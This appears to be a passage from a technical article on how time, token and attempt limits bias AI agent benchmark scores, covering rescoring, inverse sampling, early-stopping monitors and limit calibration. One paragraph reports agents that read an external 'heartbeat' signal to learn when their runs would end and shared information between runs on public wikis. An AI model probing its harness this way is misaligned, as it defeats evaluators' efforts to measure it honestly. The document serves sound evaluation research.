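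Rescoring would give very misleading results for Astra. Only 3% of its runs ended more than 5% before the requested time, so rescoring its runs at half that time would turn about 97% of them into timeouts. Yet on 64% of tasks, Astra's score was the same for the longest request as for the shortest. It had often done enough to earn that score early and kept going because the prompt asked it to. In 14 of 158 runs with classifiable transcripts, it appeared to finish and then put itself to sleep. For these runs, the recorded run time is a poor measure of when the answer was ready.

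Fable mostly took as long as the task needed. It ran over the requested time on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest, so its run times would be a better basis for rescoring. Open-ended tasks were an exception. On one optimisation problem, Fable ran for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150 minutes. Stopping early sometimes lowered the score. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

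These were requests to keep working, which an agent may treat differently from a maximum running time. Each agent also ran only once at each duration on each task, so some of the differences on individual tasks are due to chance.

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of knowing the budget. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a fixed number of searches and page visits for each question in BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions. In some runs, a message after each tool call showed the remaining budget.

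| Budget for each tool | Budget shown | Accuracy | Average searches used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.9 |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.5 |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.2 |
| 100 | Yes | 14.6% | – |

At a budget of 10 searches, the message raised accuracy by 2.5 points, slightly more than the gain from increasing the budget to 100 without it. Without the message, the agent used only 14 of its 100 searches because it stopped when it believed it had an answer or was stuck. It should be valid to rescore those 100-search runs at a budget of 10, since nothing in them depended on the budget until it ran out. With the message, the agent could plan around the total, so the shorter budget would need its own runs.

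Training can strengthen an agent's response to its budget. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained small Qwen3.5 models on AppWorld, where agents carry out requests in simulated apps by writing Python. The prompt stated the total and remaining budget at every turn. Before this training, the larger model succeeded only 37% of the time within a budget of 36 steps, even though it was given the same budget information.

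Three versions of the larger model, trained with rewards that depended on the step budget, made about 1.9 app calls per step when they had 10 steps and 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32. A version trained only on task success made about one call per step at every budget. The budget-trained versions do more in each step when they have fewer steps, so cutting a 32-step run off at step 10 would understate what they can do in 10 steps. Part of the difference could come from selection, because the averages cover only runs that finished within the budget, and runs with few calls per step may not have finished in 10. Lamb and colleagues avoid rescoring long runs at shorter limits by measuring success separately for every stated budget.

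An agent's response to a time limit also depends on the model and on how the evaluator presents the time. *Timely Machine* (2026) cut models' time budgets by a quarter. Qwen3-8B failed to finish its reasoning in time, while GPT-5.1 tended to switch to a single round of reasoning. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) tested timed negotiations. Showing the models how much time remained helped, but repeating the original deadline at each turn did not reliably help. A general reminder to hurry sometimes worked better than a countdown. Two evaluations with the same limit can therefore produce different scores if one shows a countdown and the other states the deadline once.

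A limit can influence an agent even when the prompt doesn't mention it. *Budget Internalization* (2026) studied models trained under a fixed token cutoff. Training on artificially shortened solutions raised accuracy by 9.3 points at a budget of 8K tokens and lowered it by 38.4 points at 64K. Training on solutions that had ended naturally within the budget lowered accuracy by 1.4 points at 8K and raised it by 4.3 points at 64K. A model that has learned a habit from its training cutoff behaves the same under every limit the evaluator sets, so rescoring still works. But even with a long limit, the evaluator can't measure what the model could have done without the habit.

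Rescored curves are common in reports on how performance grows with computing. AISI plotted success on its cybersecurity tasks against the tokens used and found that about 8% of the tasks were solved only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens. The success rate at 1 million tokens on this curve matches the score under a 1-million-token limit only if the agents would have worked the same way with that limit.

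An evaluator can check this by running a random sample of tasks under the real shorter limit and comparing the result with the rescored result. Runs under both standard and extended limits, like those Buchanan and colleagues collected on Terminal-Bench, allow this comparison. The evaluator could instead run every task at each limit, which requires more runs. *TML-Bench* does this for its three limits, on the grounds that producing a fast baseline and improving a model step by step are different capabilities.

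### Retrying until a run passes

Suppose an evaluator attempts a task until the agent passes, then records the share of attempts that passed. Each attempt is independent and passes with probability p. If the first pass comes on attempt N, the recorded pass rate is 1/N. Its expected value follows from the chance that N equals n, which is p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹:

E[1/N] = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹/n = p/(1 − p) · Σ (1 − p)ⁿ/n = p · ln(1/p)/(1 − p)

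The last step uses the series Σ qⁿ/n = ln(1/(1 − q)), with q = 1 − p. For a task that the agent passes half the time, the expected record is 0.5 × 0.693/0.5, or about 69%.

The proof of the batch identity no longer works because the order of the attempts matters. Two attempts can be recorded as "fail, pass" but not as "pass, fail", because the evaluator would have stopped after the pass. With a fixed deadline, both orders would be possible and equally likely.

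Pooling all attempts across tasks causes a different error. Suppose half the tasks have a pass rate of 90% and half have 10%, so the correct average is 50%. An easy task takes 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 attempts on average to pass, and a hard one takes 10. Together, one easy task and one hard task produce two passes in an average of 11.11 attempts, for a pooled rate of 18%.

Hard tasks make up half the benchmark but account for 90% of the attempts. This is length bias measured in attempts instead of minutes, since each task's weight is proportional to the number of attempts it needs. Averaging the tasks' recorded pass rates gives 60% instead, so the same attempts can make the agent look much worse or noticeably better than it is, depending on how they are averaged.

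If all tasks had the same pass rate p, pooling the attempts would be correct in the long run, because by Wald's equation the expected number of passes is p times the expected number of attempts. But when tasks differ, the decision to attempt a task again depends on how hard it is, and the attempts no longer come from one distribution.

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane published a correction in 1945 for sampling that continues until it has found a set number of cases, a method now called inverse sampling. The evaluator decides in advance to continue until the agent has passed k times, where k is at least 2. If this takes N attempts, the corrected estimate is

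(k − 1)/(N − 1)

This is the pass rate with the final attempt left out. The proof uses the same idea as the batch identity:

1. The last attempt is always a pass, because a pass is what ends the series.
2. The other N − 1 attempts contain k − 1 passes, and every order of them is equally likely.
3. Given N, the chance that the *first* attempt passed is therefore (k − 1)/(N − 1).
4. Averaged over all possible values of N, this is simply the chance that a first attempt passes, which is p.

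| True pass rate | Expected record, stopping at first pass | Expected record, stopping at second pass | Expected value with Haldane's correction, second pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94.8% | 93.2% | 90% |
| 50% | 69.3% | 61.4% | 50% |
| 10% | 25.6% | 16.5% | 10% |

The correction doesn't work if the evaluator stops at the first pass, because only failures remain once that pass is left out. In that case, the evaluator can use the result of the first attempt alone, which is unbiased but noisy.

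Haldane's formula also requires that attempts on a task be independent and have the same chance of passing. Attempts don't meet this requirement if the agent reads notes from its failed attempts or the evaluator improves the prompt between attempts. The formula applies to one task at a time, so the evaluator needs to calculate a result for each task and then average them. If each attempt has a time limit, the result is a timed pass rate.

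An agent may never reach the target on some tasks, so an evaluator would also set a maximum number of attempts. The same argument covers this case. If the agent reaches k passes within that maximum, the estimate is still (k − 1)/(N − 1). Otherwise, it is the share of attempts that passed, because the passes and failures could have come in any order. With a target of two passes and a maximum of ten attempts, a task with one pass in ten has an estimated pass rate of 10%.

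### Monitors that stop runs early

A monitor is a program that watches a run and ends it if failure looks likely. Monitors are used to save money, but they also censor the data. Statisticians call censoring informative when stopping a run early indicates how it would have ended. A good monitor makes censoring as informative as possible, because it is designed to stop only the runs that would fail.

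In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for agents that fix software bugs. The monitor, a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters, reads the bug report and the agent's last eight steps. They applied it to recorded runs from SWE-bench Verified that had already ended, so the outcome of every run it would have stopped is known. The evaluator chooses what share of the runs that would have succeeded the monitor may stop.

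The test data for Qwen3.6-27B are 500 runs, five on each of 100 tasks, and 66.6% of the runs passed. The last two columns, calculated from the paper's figures, show the scores an evaluator would have published with the monitor on.

| Successful runs the monitor may stop | Runs stopped | Stopped runs that would have passed | Score if stopped runs count as failures | Score if the evaluator drops them |
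|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no monitor) | 0% | – | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| 5% | 13.4% | 24% | 63.4% | 73.2% |
| 10% | 21.8% | 30% | 60.0% | 76.7% |
| 25% | 38.8% | 41% | 50.6% | 82.7% |

In every row, dropping the stopped runs produces a larger error than counting them as failures. A perfect monitor would stop only runs that were going to fail, so counting them as failures would give the correct pass rate and dropping them would inflate it.

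Wang and colleagues also tested a rule based only on the number of steps. At the 5% setting, it would have stopped 9.8% of the runs, about a third of which would have passed. The monitor would have stopped more runs with the same loss of successes, and it would have saved 20.4% of all tokens, versus 11.4% for the step rule.

An agent can also monitor itself. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs by five models, then showed each model its own runs up to each turn and asked how much budget it still needed or whether the task had become impossible. Stopping at the first "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points. The models usually reported failure late. In failed runs, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

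False alarms in such a scheme can introduce length bias. GPT-5.2 Instant wrongly answered "impossible" at 183 of 2,776 points in successful runs. One such answer is enough to end a run, so a long successful run has more chances to be stopped by mistake than a short one.

The worst-case range still holds when a monitor stops runs, because it requires no assumption about why they stopped. At the 5% setting, the untimed pass rate must lie between 63.4% and 63.4% + 13.4% = 76.8%. If the monitor's error rate is known, the evaluator can get a much more precise estimate by dividing 63.4% by 0.95, the share of successful runs that the monitor should let finish. This gives 66.7%, which is almost exactly right.

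In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) designed a monitor that stops runs likely to fail and is meant to guarantee that a share of successful runs, chosen by the user, survives all its checks. It reads the model's internal activations, which predict failure from the first round of interaction. At a target of 90%, it saved 1.5 to 8.8 times as much computing as the best version with a single check. If at least 90% of successful runs do survive, a score of 45% with the monitor means the pass rate would be between 45% and 50% if no runs were stopped. This estimate requires the guarantee to hold for the agent and tasks being evaluated, which the evaluator can verify only by letting some runs finish.

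A monitor can also restart the runs it stops. At the 25% setting, Wang and colleagues restarted the stopped runs from scratch, and the final pass rate was 66.8%, almost the same as without a monitor. Of the 194 stopped runs, 80 would have passed if left alone, and about 81 passed after the restart. The monitor seems mainly to have detected hard tasks rather than unlucky runs. If it had stopped mostly unlucky runs, restarting them would have raised the pass rate.

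When the new run could also use the code changes from the stopped one, the pass rate rose to 71.8%. This setup used 43.8% more tokens than running each task once. Because the agent had a monitor and a second attempt, an evaluator shouldn't compare its score with single-attempt scores.

### Monitors that extend runs

Giving extra time to promising runs is informative in the opposite direction. Suppose the 20 hard runs in the invented benchmark reach the 30-minute limit, and the evaluator extends the ten that look best. Six of those pass, but only two of the other ten would have. The score is 72% + 6% = 78%, 2 points too low. Assuming that the extended runs were typical of all 20 would give 72% + 20% × 60% = 84%, 4 points too high. The ten runs that stopped at the limit could have added 0 to 10 points, so without assumptions about them, the score with extra time for all 20 could be anywhere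 from 78% to 88%.

### Why discarding the stopped run is no cure

Dropping the runs that a monitor stops gave 73.2% instead of 66.6% in the mildest example above. The remaining runs are no longer a random sample, because they are only the ones the monitor did not stop. The correction by Murray and colleagues also discards computations, but it selects them by their place in a rotation, whereas a monitor decides which run to stop, and when, from the run's own output.

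Haldane's correction also discards data, namely the last attempt. This works because the stopping rule fixes that attempt's result in advance and leaves the order of the others random. A monitor's decision to stop doesn't fix the last result in advance or leave the order of the earlier ones random.

### When weighting can repair the damage

Weighting the finished runs works only if stopped and finished runs with the same recorded features have the same chance of passing, and if some runs with those features finish.

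A monitor with a fixed threshold makes it hard to meet both conditions. If the recorded features include the monitor's risk score, no run above the threshold finishes, so there are no comparable finished runs to give the extra weight to. If the features leave out the score, the stopped runs usually have worse prospects than the finished runs they are matched with.

The exception is a monitor whose alarm adds no information to the recorded features. The restart experiment suggests that the bug-fixing monitor was close to this, since the runs it stopped would have passed about as often as fresh attempts at the same tasks. Weighting the finished runs within each task might then give roughly the right pass rate, as long as every task has some finished runs. But an evaluator would need the restarts, or some unstopped runs, to know whether the monitor qualifies.

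Randomizing the decision to stop solves the problem. Suppose the harness stops a run with 80% probability when the alarm goes off and otherwise lets it finish. In 1,000 runs like those at the 25% setting, the alarm would go off in about 388. About 78 of these would continue, and 32 of them would pass. Each pass counts as five, because only one in five runs with an alarm continues, so the 32 represent 160 passes. Together with the 506 passes in runs without an alarm, this gives the correct pass rate of 66.6%. If the alarm can go off several times, each finished run is weighted by one divided by its probability of continuing past every alarm in that run.

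Stopping is harder to correct for when a person watches the runs and ends the ones that look hopeless. The record rarely contains everything the person noticed, and nobody knows how likely they were to let a given run continue.

### Recording the stop without enforcing it

Preselection still works if the monitor watches the preselected runs but has no power over them. When the alarm goes off in one of them, the harness records the time and lets the run continue. In all other runs, the alarm ends the run as usual. The estimate is then

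share of all runs that pass without an alarm + share of preselected runs that pass after an alarm

The proof is the same as for a time limit, with "the alarm went off" in place of "the run lasted longer than c". Until the alarm, preselected and ordinary runs are treated identically, so the alarm is equally likely in both groups. Preselected runs continue after the alarm, so we can use them to measure how often runs with an alarm go on to pass. The monitor can use any method to decide, and it could even be a person, as long as that person doesn't know which runs are preselected.

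For Qwen3.6-27B at the 5% setting, the expected estimate from 1,000 runs with 100 preselected would be 63.4% + 3.2% = 66.6%. If the runs are independent, its standard error would be about 2.2 percentage points, compared with 1.5 if all 1,000 runs finished.

Wang et al. and Lin et al. applied their stopping rules to complete recordings, so in effect they preselected every run. This approach measures a monitor's mistakes most precisely but saves nothing during data collection.

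The agent must not be able to tell whether its run is preselected. If the alarm sends it a warning and it is still running a minute later, it can infer that nobody will stop it. A stated time limit has the same weakness, because an agent with a clock can see that its 30 minutes are over. A silent monitor is easier to conceal, because the agent can't detect when the alarm went off.

Agents may also look for this information themselves. *AgentTime* cites a public investigation of agents that used an external "heartbeat" signal to find out when their runs would end and shared information between runs on public wikis. The agents are believed to come from internal OpenAI runs. If agents can learn from earlier runs which runs the harness really stops, the preselected runs no longer show what the others would have done.

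## Which pass rate should be reported, and how should the limit be set?

With preselected runs, an evaluator can estimate both the timed and the untimed pass rate, so which one to headline depends on how it will be used. The timed rate is more useful to someone choosing a coding assistant, who has to wait for it and pay for it. For testing whether a model could break into a company's network, the untimed rate is more useful, because the tester mainly needs to know whether the model can do so at all.

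### The case for a limit

An agent that fixes a bug in ten minutes is worth more to most users than one that needs ten hours, and only a pass rate measured under a time limit reflects the difference. Anthropic considers both tight and generous limits "legitimate things to test" and objects only to publishing a score without stating the limits used. Users also differ in how long they will wait, so a score measured with a 30-minute limit is little help to someone who will wait only five minutes.

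Limits can also keep measurements comparable across models. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens for this reason when it tracks cybersecurity skills. AISI reports the results as time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a 50% time horizon as the task length at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time, where task length is how long the task takes a skilled person. According to ITPro, AISI says that success rates without the cap are too high to calculate a horizon.

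The difficulty then comes from the cap rather than the tasks, which is an argument for harder tasks. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of its longest tasks even with the cap.

### The case against one

If a test underestimates a model's dangerous abilities, the model may be released without the safeguards it needs, while an overestimate may lead to unnecessary safeguards. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular in March 2026, gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a threshold in a risk assessment.

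Later measurements support this. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens increases the leading models' 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation if the suite's longest task is still the 12-hour one AISI reported earlier. More direct evidence comes from The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

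These results also weaken the comparability argument for a fixed cap. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so the cap holds them back more. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the fitted trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Even when every model gets the same budget, the apparent rate of progress depends on the size of that budget.

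An untimed pass rate may be impossible to measure. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance on two simulated networks rose with the logarithm of the compute used, with no plateau, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of points. Wherever the evaluator stops, the result is still a pass rate under a limit. A run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and at most $60, but a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several runs of each.

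How much a limit understates models' performance also varies by subject. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores at typical published token budgets with their scores at far larger ones. The table shows the average gain for six models.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
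| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Terminal-Bench's time limits may still distort pass rates, even though the gain there was small. The 7.3 million tokens correspond to 3.3 hours, the longest official limit, but some tasks allow only ten minutes. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 tasks and varied widely between models.

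Safety testers need results at small budgets too, because a model that needs $10,000 for an attack poses a different risk from one that needs $10. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at large budgets indicate what a well-funded attacker could achieve, and results at small budgets what people with few resources could.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports time horizons for software tasks. These are easy to confuse with time limits. METR (2026) explains that a five-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI works alone for five hours, since models usually finish much faster than people. METR's original 2025 study gave the models no time limit and a generous token limit, so a run could fail only by giving a wrong answer. METR moved the evaluations to Inspect for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), but the announcement doesn't state the limits. AISI notes that METR's results suggest the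 gains from very large token budgets may not extend to all software tasks.

### How Terminal-Bench 4.0 arrived at eight hours

An evaluator who wants a score close to the untimed pass rate can look for a time limit that hardly affects the score. Terminal-Bench 4.0 used a method that Anthropic had developed for memory and processors. The maintainers ran the tasks with far more resources than they expected agents to need, then chose a setting that left the scores unchanged. The time limit they chose was eight hours for every task.

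Timeouts are now rare, and most of the remaining errors are refusals and responses that exceed the maximum output length. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes times out. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, more than three times the 6.5 billion that Claude Opus 5 used, and its run times varied widely. Its score therefore still partly reflects the time limit, while most of the scores it is ranked against are close to what they would be without one.

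Calibrating a time limit by comparing separate batches of runs takes a lot of data. If an evaluator runs 500 attempts with an eight-hour limit and another 500 with a two-hour limit, and about 70% pass in each batch, the standard error of the difference is 2.9 points, so a loss of four or five points could easily go unnoticed. Counting how many of the eight-hour runs passed after the second hour is much more precise. If none of 500 independent runs did, the true share of such late passes is probably below 0.6%. This count shows the effect of a two-hour limit only if agents don't adjust their behavior to a stated limit.

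Buchanan and colleagues object to calibrating limits on any particular set of agents, because the next model may work differently. Tuning each limit to agents' results would also take repeated experiments and add another subjective choice. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, where a task's resources were too tight, they raised them to at least 1.5 times what the known correct solution and the grading code needed. Anyone can check this rule by running the solution. They left other limits as the task writers had set them, since the limit is part of the intended difficulty.

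But a reference solution is already written, so its run time doesn't include the time needed to work it out. If the script and its grading take four minutes, the rule requires a limit of at least six. With a six-minute limit, an agent that spends five minutes reading files and writing the same script will run out of time. The rule ensures that a task is possible within the limit, but the limit can still affect scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, more than half of all failed runs were still timeouts.

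Evaluators can combine the two methods, using the reference solution to set a minimum and long agent runs to decide how far above it the limit should be. Scores obtained under an old limit don't carry over to a new one. Terminal-Bench now changes the first number of its version, as in the step from 3.0 to 4.0, when a change such as a new time limit means that evaluators must rerun their agents. A new second number means that they only need to regrade.

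### Choosing a limit by cost

AISI also describes a measure from Irregular called cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high when budgets are very small, because few attempts succeed, and when budgets are very large, because money is wasted on runs that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests looking for the intermediate budget with the lowest cost per success.

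That budget can still hide a lot. In the invented benchmark, with cost measured in minutes, the lowest cost per success comes from stopping every run at five minutes:

| Time limit | Minutes used by 100 runs | Passes | Minutes per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 500 | 72 | 6.9 |
| 30 minutes | 1,000 | 72 | 13.9 |
| 60 minutes | 1,600 | 80 | 20 |

The limit that minimizes running time per success excludes every pass on a hard task. For the hard tasks alone, success is impossible with a limit under an hour, and a one-hour limit requires 150 minutes of running time per success, including failed runs, so the same method would give a one-hour limit. AISI and Irregular applied the method to subsets of difficult tasks, which reduces this problem.

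### Which clock?

Inspect's limits differ in which random delays they exclude. In the table, a turn is one call to the model and may produce several messages.

| Limit | What it counts | Delays it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time | Every minute | None |
| Working time | Clock time minus recognised waits | Waits for a free connection, failed requests and retries, waits for a person's approval |
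| Turns or messages | Calls to the model, or messages in the conversation | All |
| Tokens | Text the model reads and writes | All |
| Cost | Tokens at their current prices | All |

Clock time suits a test of user experience, because users wait for slow servers too. For a test of ability, working time excludes only some of the delays the agent didn't cause. According to UK AISI's Inspect manual, it leaves out failed requests but includes the full duration of successful ones, however slowly the server produces the text. With some providers, Inspect can't separate failed requests from successful ones, so retries count as well and the same limit becomes stricter.

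Working time can also be too low, because a program the agent has left running in the background continues during waits that aren't counted. The manual therefore recommends adding an ordinary time limit, for example 30 minutes of clock time alongside 10 minutes of working time.

Delays don't count toward token and turn limits, but these limits can't end a hung command. Inspect checks them when the agent calls the model, and an agent waiting for a command to finish makes no calls, so they need a time limit as a backstop too.

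By default, Inspect's token limit includes the conversation that the model rereads at every turn, so each turn uses more of the budget than the last. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation, 50 turns use about 2.5 million tokens and 100 turns use about 10 million. An evaluator can avoid this growth by counting only the tokens that the model writes, or reduce it by counting the text the model reads at a tenth of its length. McFadyen and colleagues slowed the growth by replacing earlier turns with a summary whenever the conversation exceeded 130,000 tokens.

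All of these limits cut off long runs, because hard tasks use more of every limited resource. AISI looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. The tokens required were roughly proportional to the time a person would need, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times the tokens. The earlier error formulas still apply, with tokens in place of minutes. Under a token limit, a slow server no longer lowers an agent's pass rate, but using more tokens than necessary does.

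### What to publish

Much of the disagreement over limits disappears if evaluators publish the pass rate as a curve, because each reader can then find the budget that matters to them. McFadyen and colleagues construct it as follows. If run i ends with a score sᵢ and first reached that score after using κᵢ tokens, it contributes

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

The curve is the average of Sᵢ(t) over all runs. If t is measured in minutes instead of tokens and a pass scores 1, this is the curve of timed pass rates described earlier. It has the same weakness if agents know their limit.

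A curve of pass rates needs a scoring rule, just as a single pass rate does. McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit up to 999 answers per run and gave credit if any was correct. On Terminal-Bench, this gave a pass rate 10.4 points higher than counting only the first submission. For a reader who expects one final answer, the curve would overstate how often agents succeed. McFadyen and colleagues also reran any attempt in which a single model call exceeded 90 minutes, which could favour faster attempts if it happened often.

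To judge whether a curve is still rising at the largest budget, they compare its height there with its height at half that budget:

growth = [y(limit) − y(limit/2)] / log₁₀ 2

One test is to estimate how many points a tenfold increase in the token budget would add at the current rate. Growth is considered weak if the estimate is below one point. A rise from 59.5% to 60% over the last doubling gives 0.5/0.301 ≈ 1.7 points, so that curve would count as still rising. By this test, all six models run on Terminal-Bench were still improving at 10 million tokens. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets" based on a similar check.

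A curve can be flat and still rise later, as in the invented benchmark. Readers could tell from its 20% timeout rate at 30 minutes that many runs had yet to finish.

Timeout rates are more informative when broken down by task. A rate of 20% could mean that every task times out on one run in five, which leaves some finished runs for each task, or that a fifth of the tasks time out every time, which leaves none for those tasks.

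A complete report on the invented benchmark would fit in a small table:

| Item | Published value |
|---|---|
| Limit | 30 minutes of clock time per run, not stated in the prompt |
| Scoring rule | Timeouts count as failures, no reruns |
| Pass rate over time | 0% before 5 minutes, 72% from 5 to 30 minutes |
| Timeout rate | 20% overall: 0% on each easy task, 100% on each hard task |
| Range for the untimed pass rate | 72% to 92%, before sampling error |

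Most of this requires no extra runs. Inspect already records the number of turns in each run and, where a token limit applies, the limit and the tokens counted towards it. AISI has called on evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell a weak model from a test with overly tight limits. It says some organisations now do this, but not consistently.

### Penalised average run time

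Researchers who compare solvers, which are programs that search for answers to logic or scheduling problems, often combine speed and success in one number. The penalised average run time, or PAR-k, counts each solved problem at its actual run time and each unsolved one at k times the limit c:

PAR-k = E[τ; solved within c] + k · c · (1 − share solved)

A lower PAR-1 is better. *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses it to compare three methods for inferring a system's internal rules from its behaviour. Each method had 300 seconds per problem on 240 randomly generated problems. The paper gives the number solved and PAR-1. The other two columns follow from these if PAR-1 counts every unsolved problem as 300 seconds.

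| Method | Solved | Average time when solved | PAR-1 | PAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation tables | 89 | 19.6 s | 196.0 s | 1,895 s |
| Classification trees | 175 | 20.8 s | 96.4 s | 828 s |
| New compositional method | 213 | 23.3 s | 54.4 s | 358 s |

Average runtime over solved problems ranks the methods in the opposite order from the number solved, probably because the methods that solve more problems also solve harder ones, which take longer. PAR-1 avoids this by averaging over all 240 problems and counting each unsolved one at the time limit. In one group of 30 problems, the observation-table method solved none, so it scored exactly the limit of 300 seconds.

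The choice of k can change which method ranks first. In another group of 30 problems, the new method solved 29 and the classification trees solved all 30. The new method has the better PAR-1, 19.6 seconds against 21.6. With PAR-10, its one failure counts as 3,000 seconds and raises its average to about 110, while the classification trees stay at 21.6. The value of k expresses how much a failure matters compared with a delay, which no measurement can settle. The penalty also doesn't estimate the missing run time, since a solver that needed 301 seconds gets the same penalty as one that would never finish.

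Zhang, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *Partition Scores Are Not System Scores*, use PAR-10 to study programs that choose a solver for each problem. With a one-hour limit, they count each timeout, crash or out-of-memory failure as ten hours. They leave out problems on which every solver gets the penalty, because these can't help in choosing between solvers. This reduces one collection from 4,021 problems to 3,565. In an agent evaluation, the same rule could remove the hardest tasks and inflate the pass rate. Zhang and colleagues also halved the time limit on that collection and found their main result almost unchanged. Agent evaluators can make the same check by rescoring their runs with a shorter limit.

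When PAR-k is used for agents, which often submit wrong answers, each wrong answer has to count as unsolved. Otherwise, an agent could improve its average by failing quickly. With that rule, the agent in the invented benchmark has a PAR-1 of 12 minutes under a 30-minute limit and 20.4 minutes under a one-hour limit. Its score gets worse even though it passes more tasks, because each remaining failure now counts as 60 minutes instead of 30. PAR scores are therefore comparable only between agents tested with the same limit and the same k.
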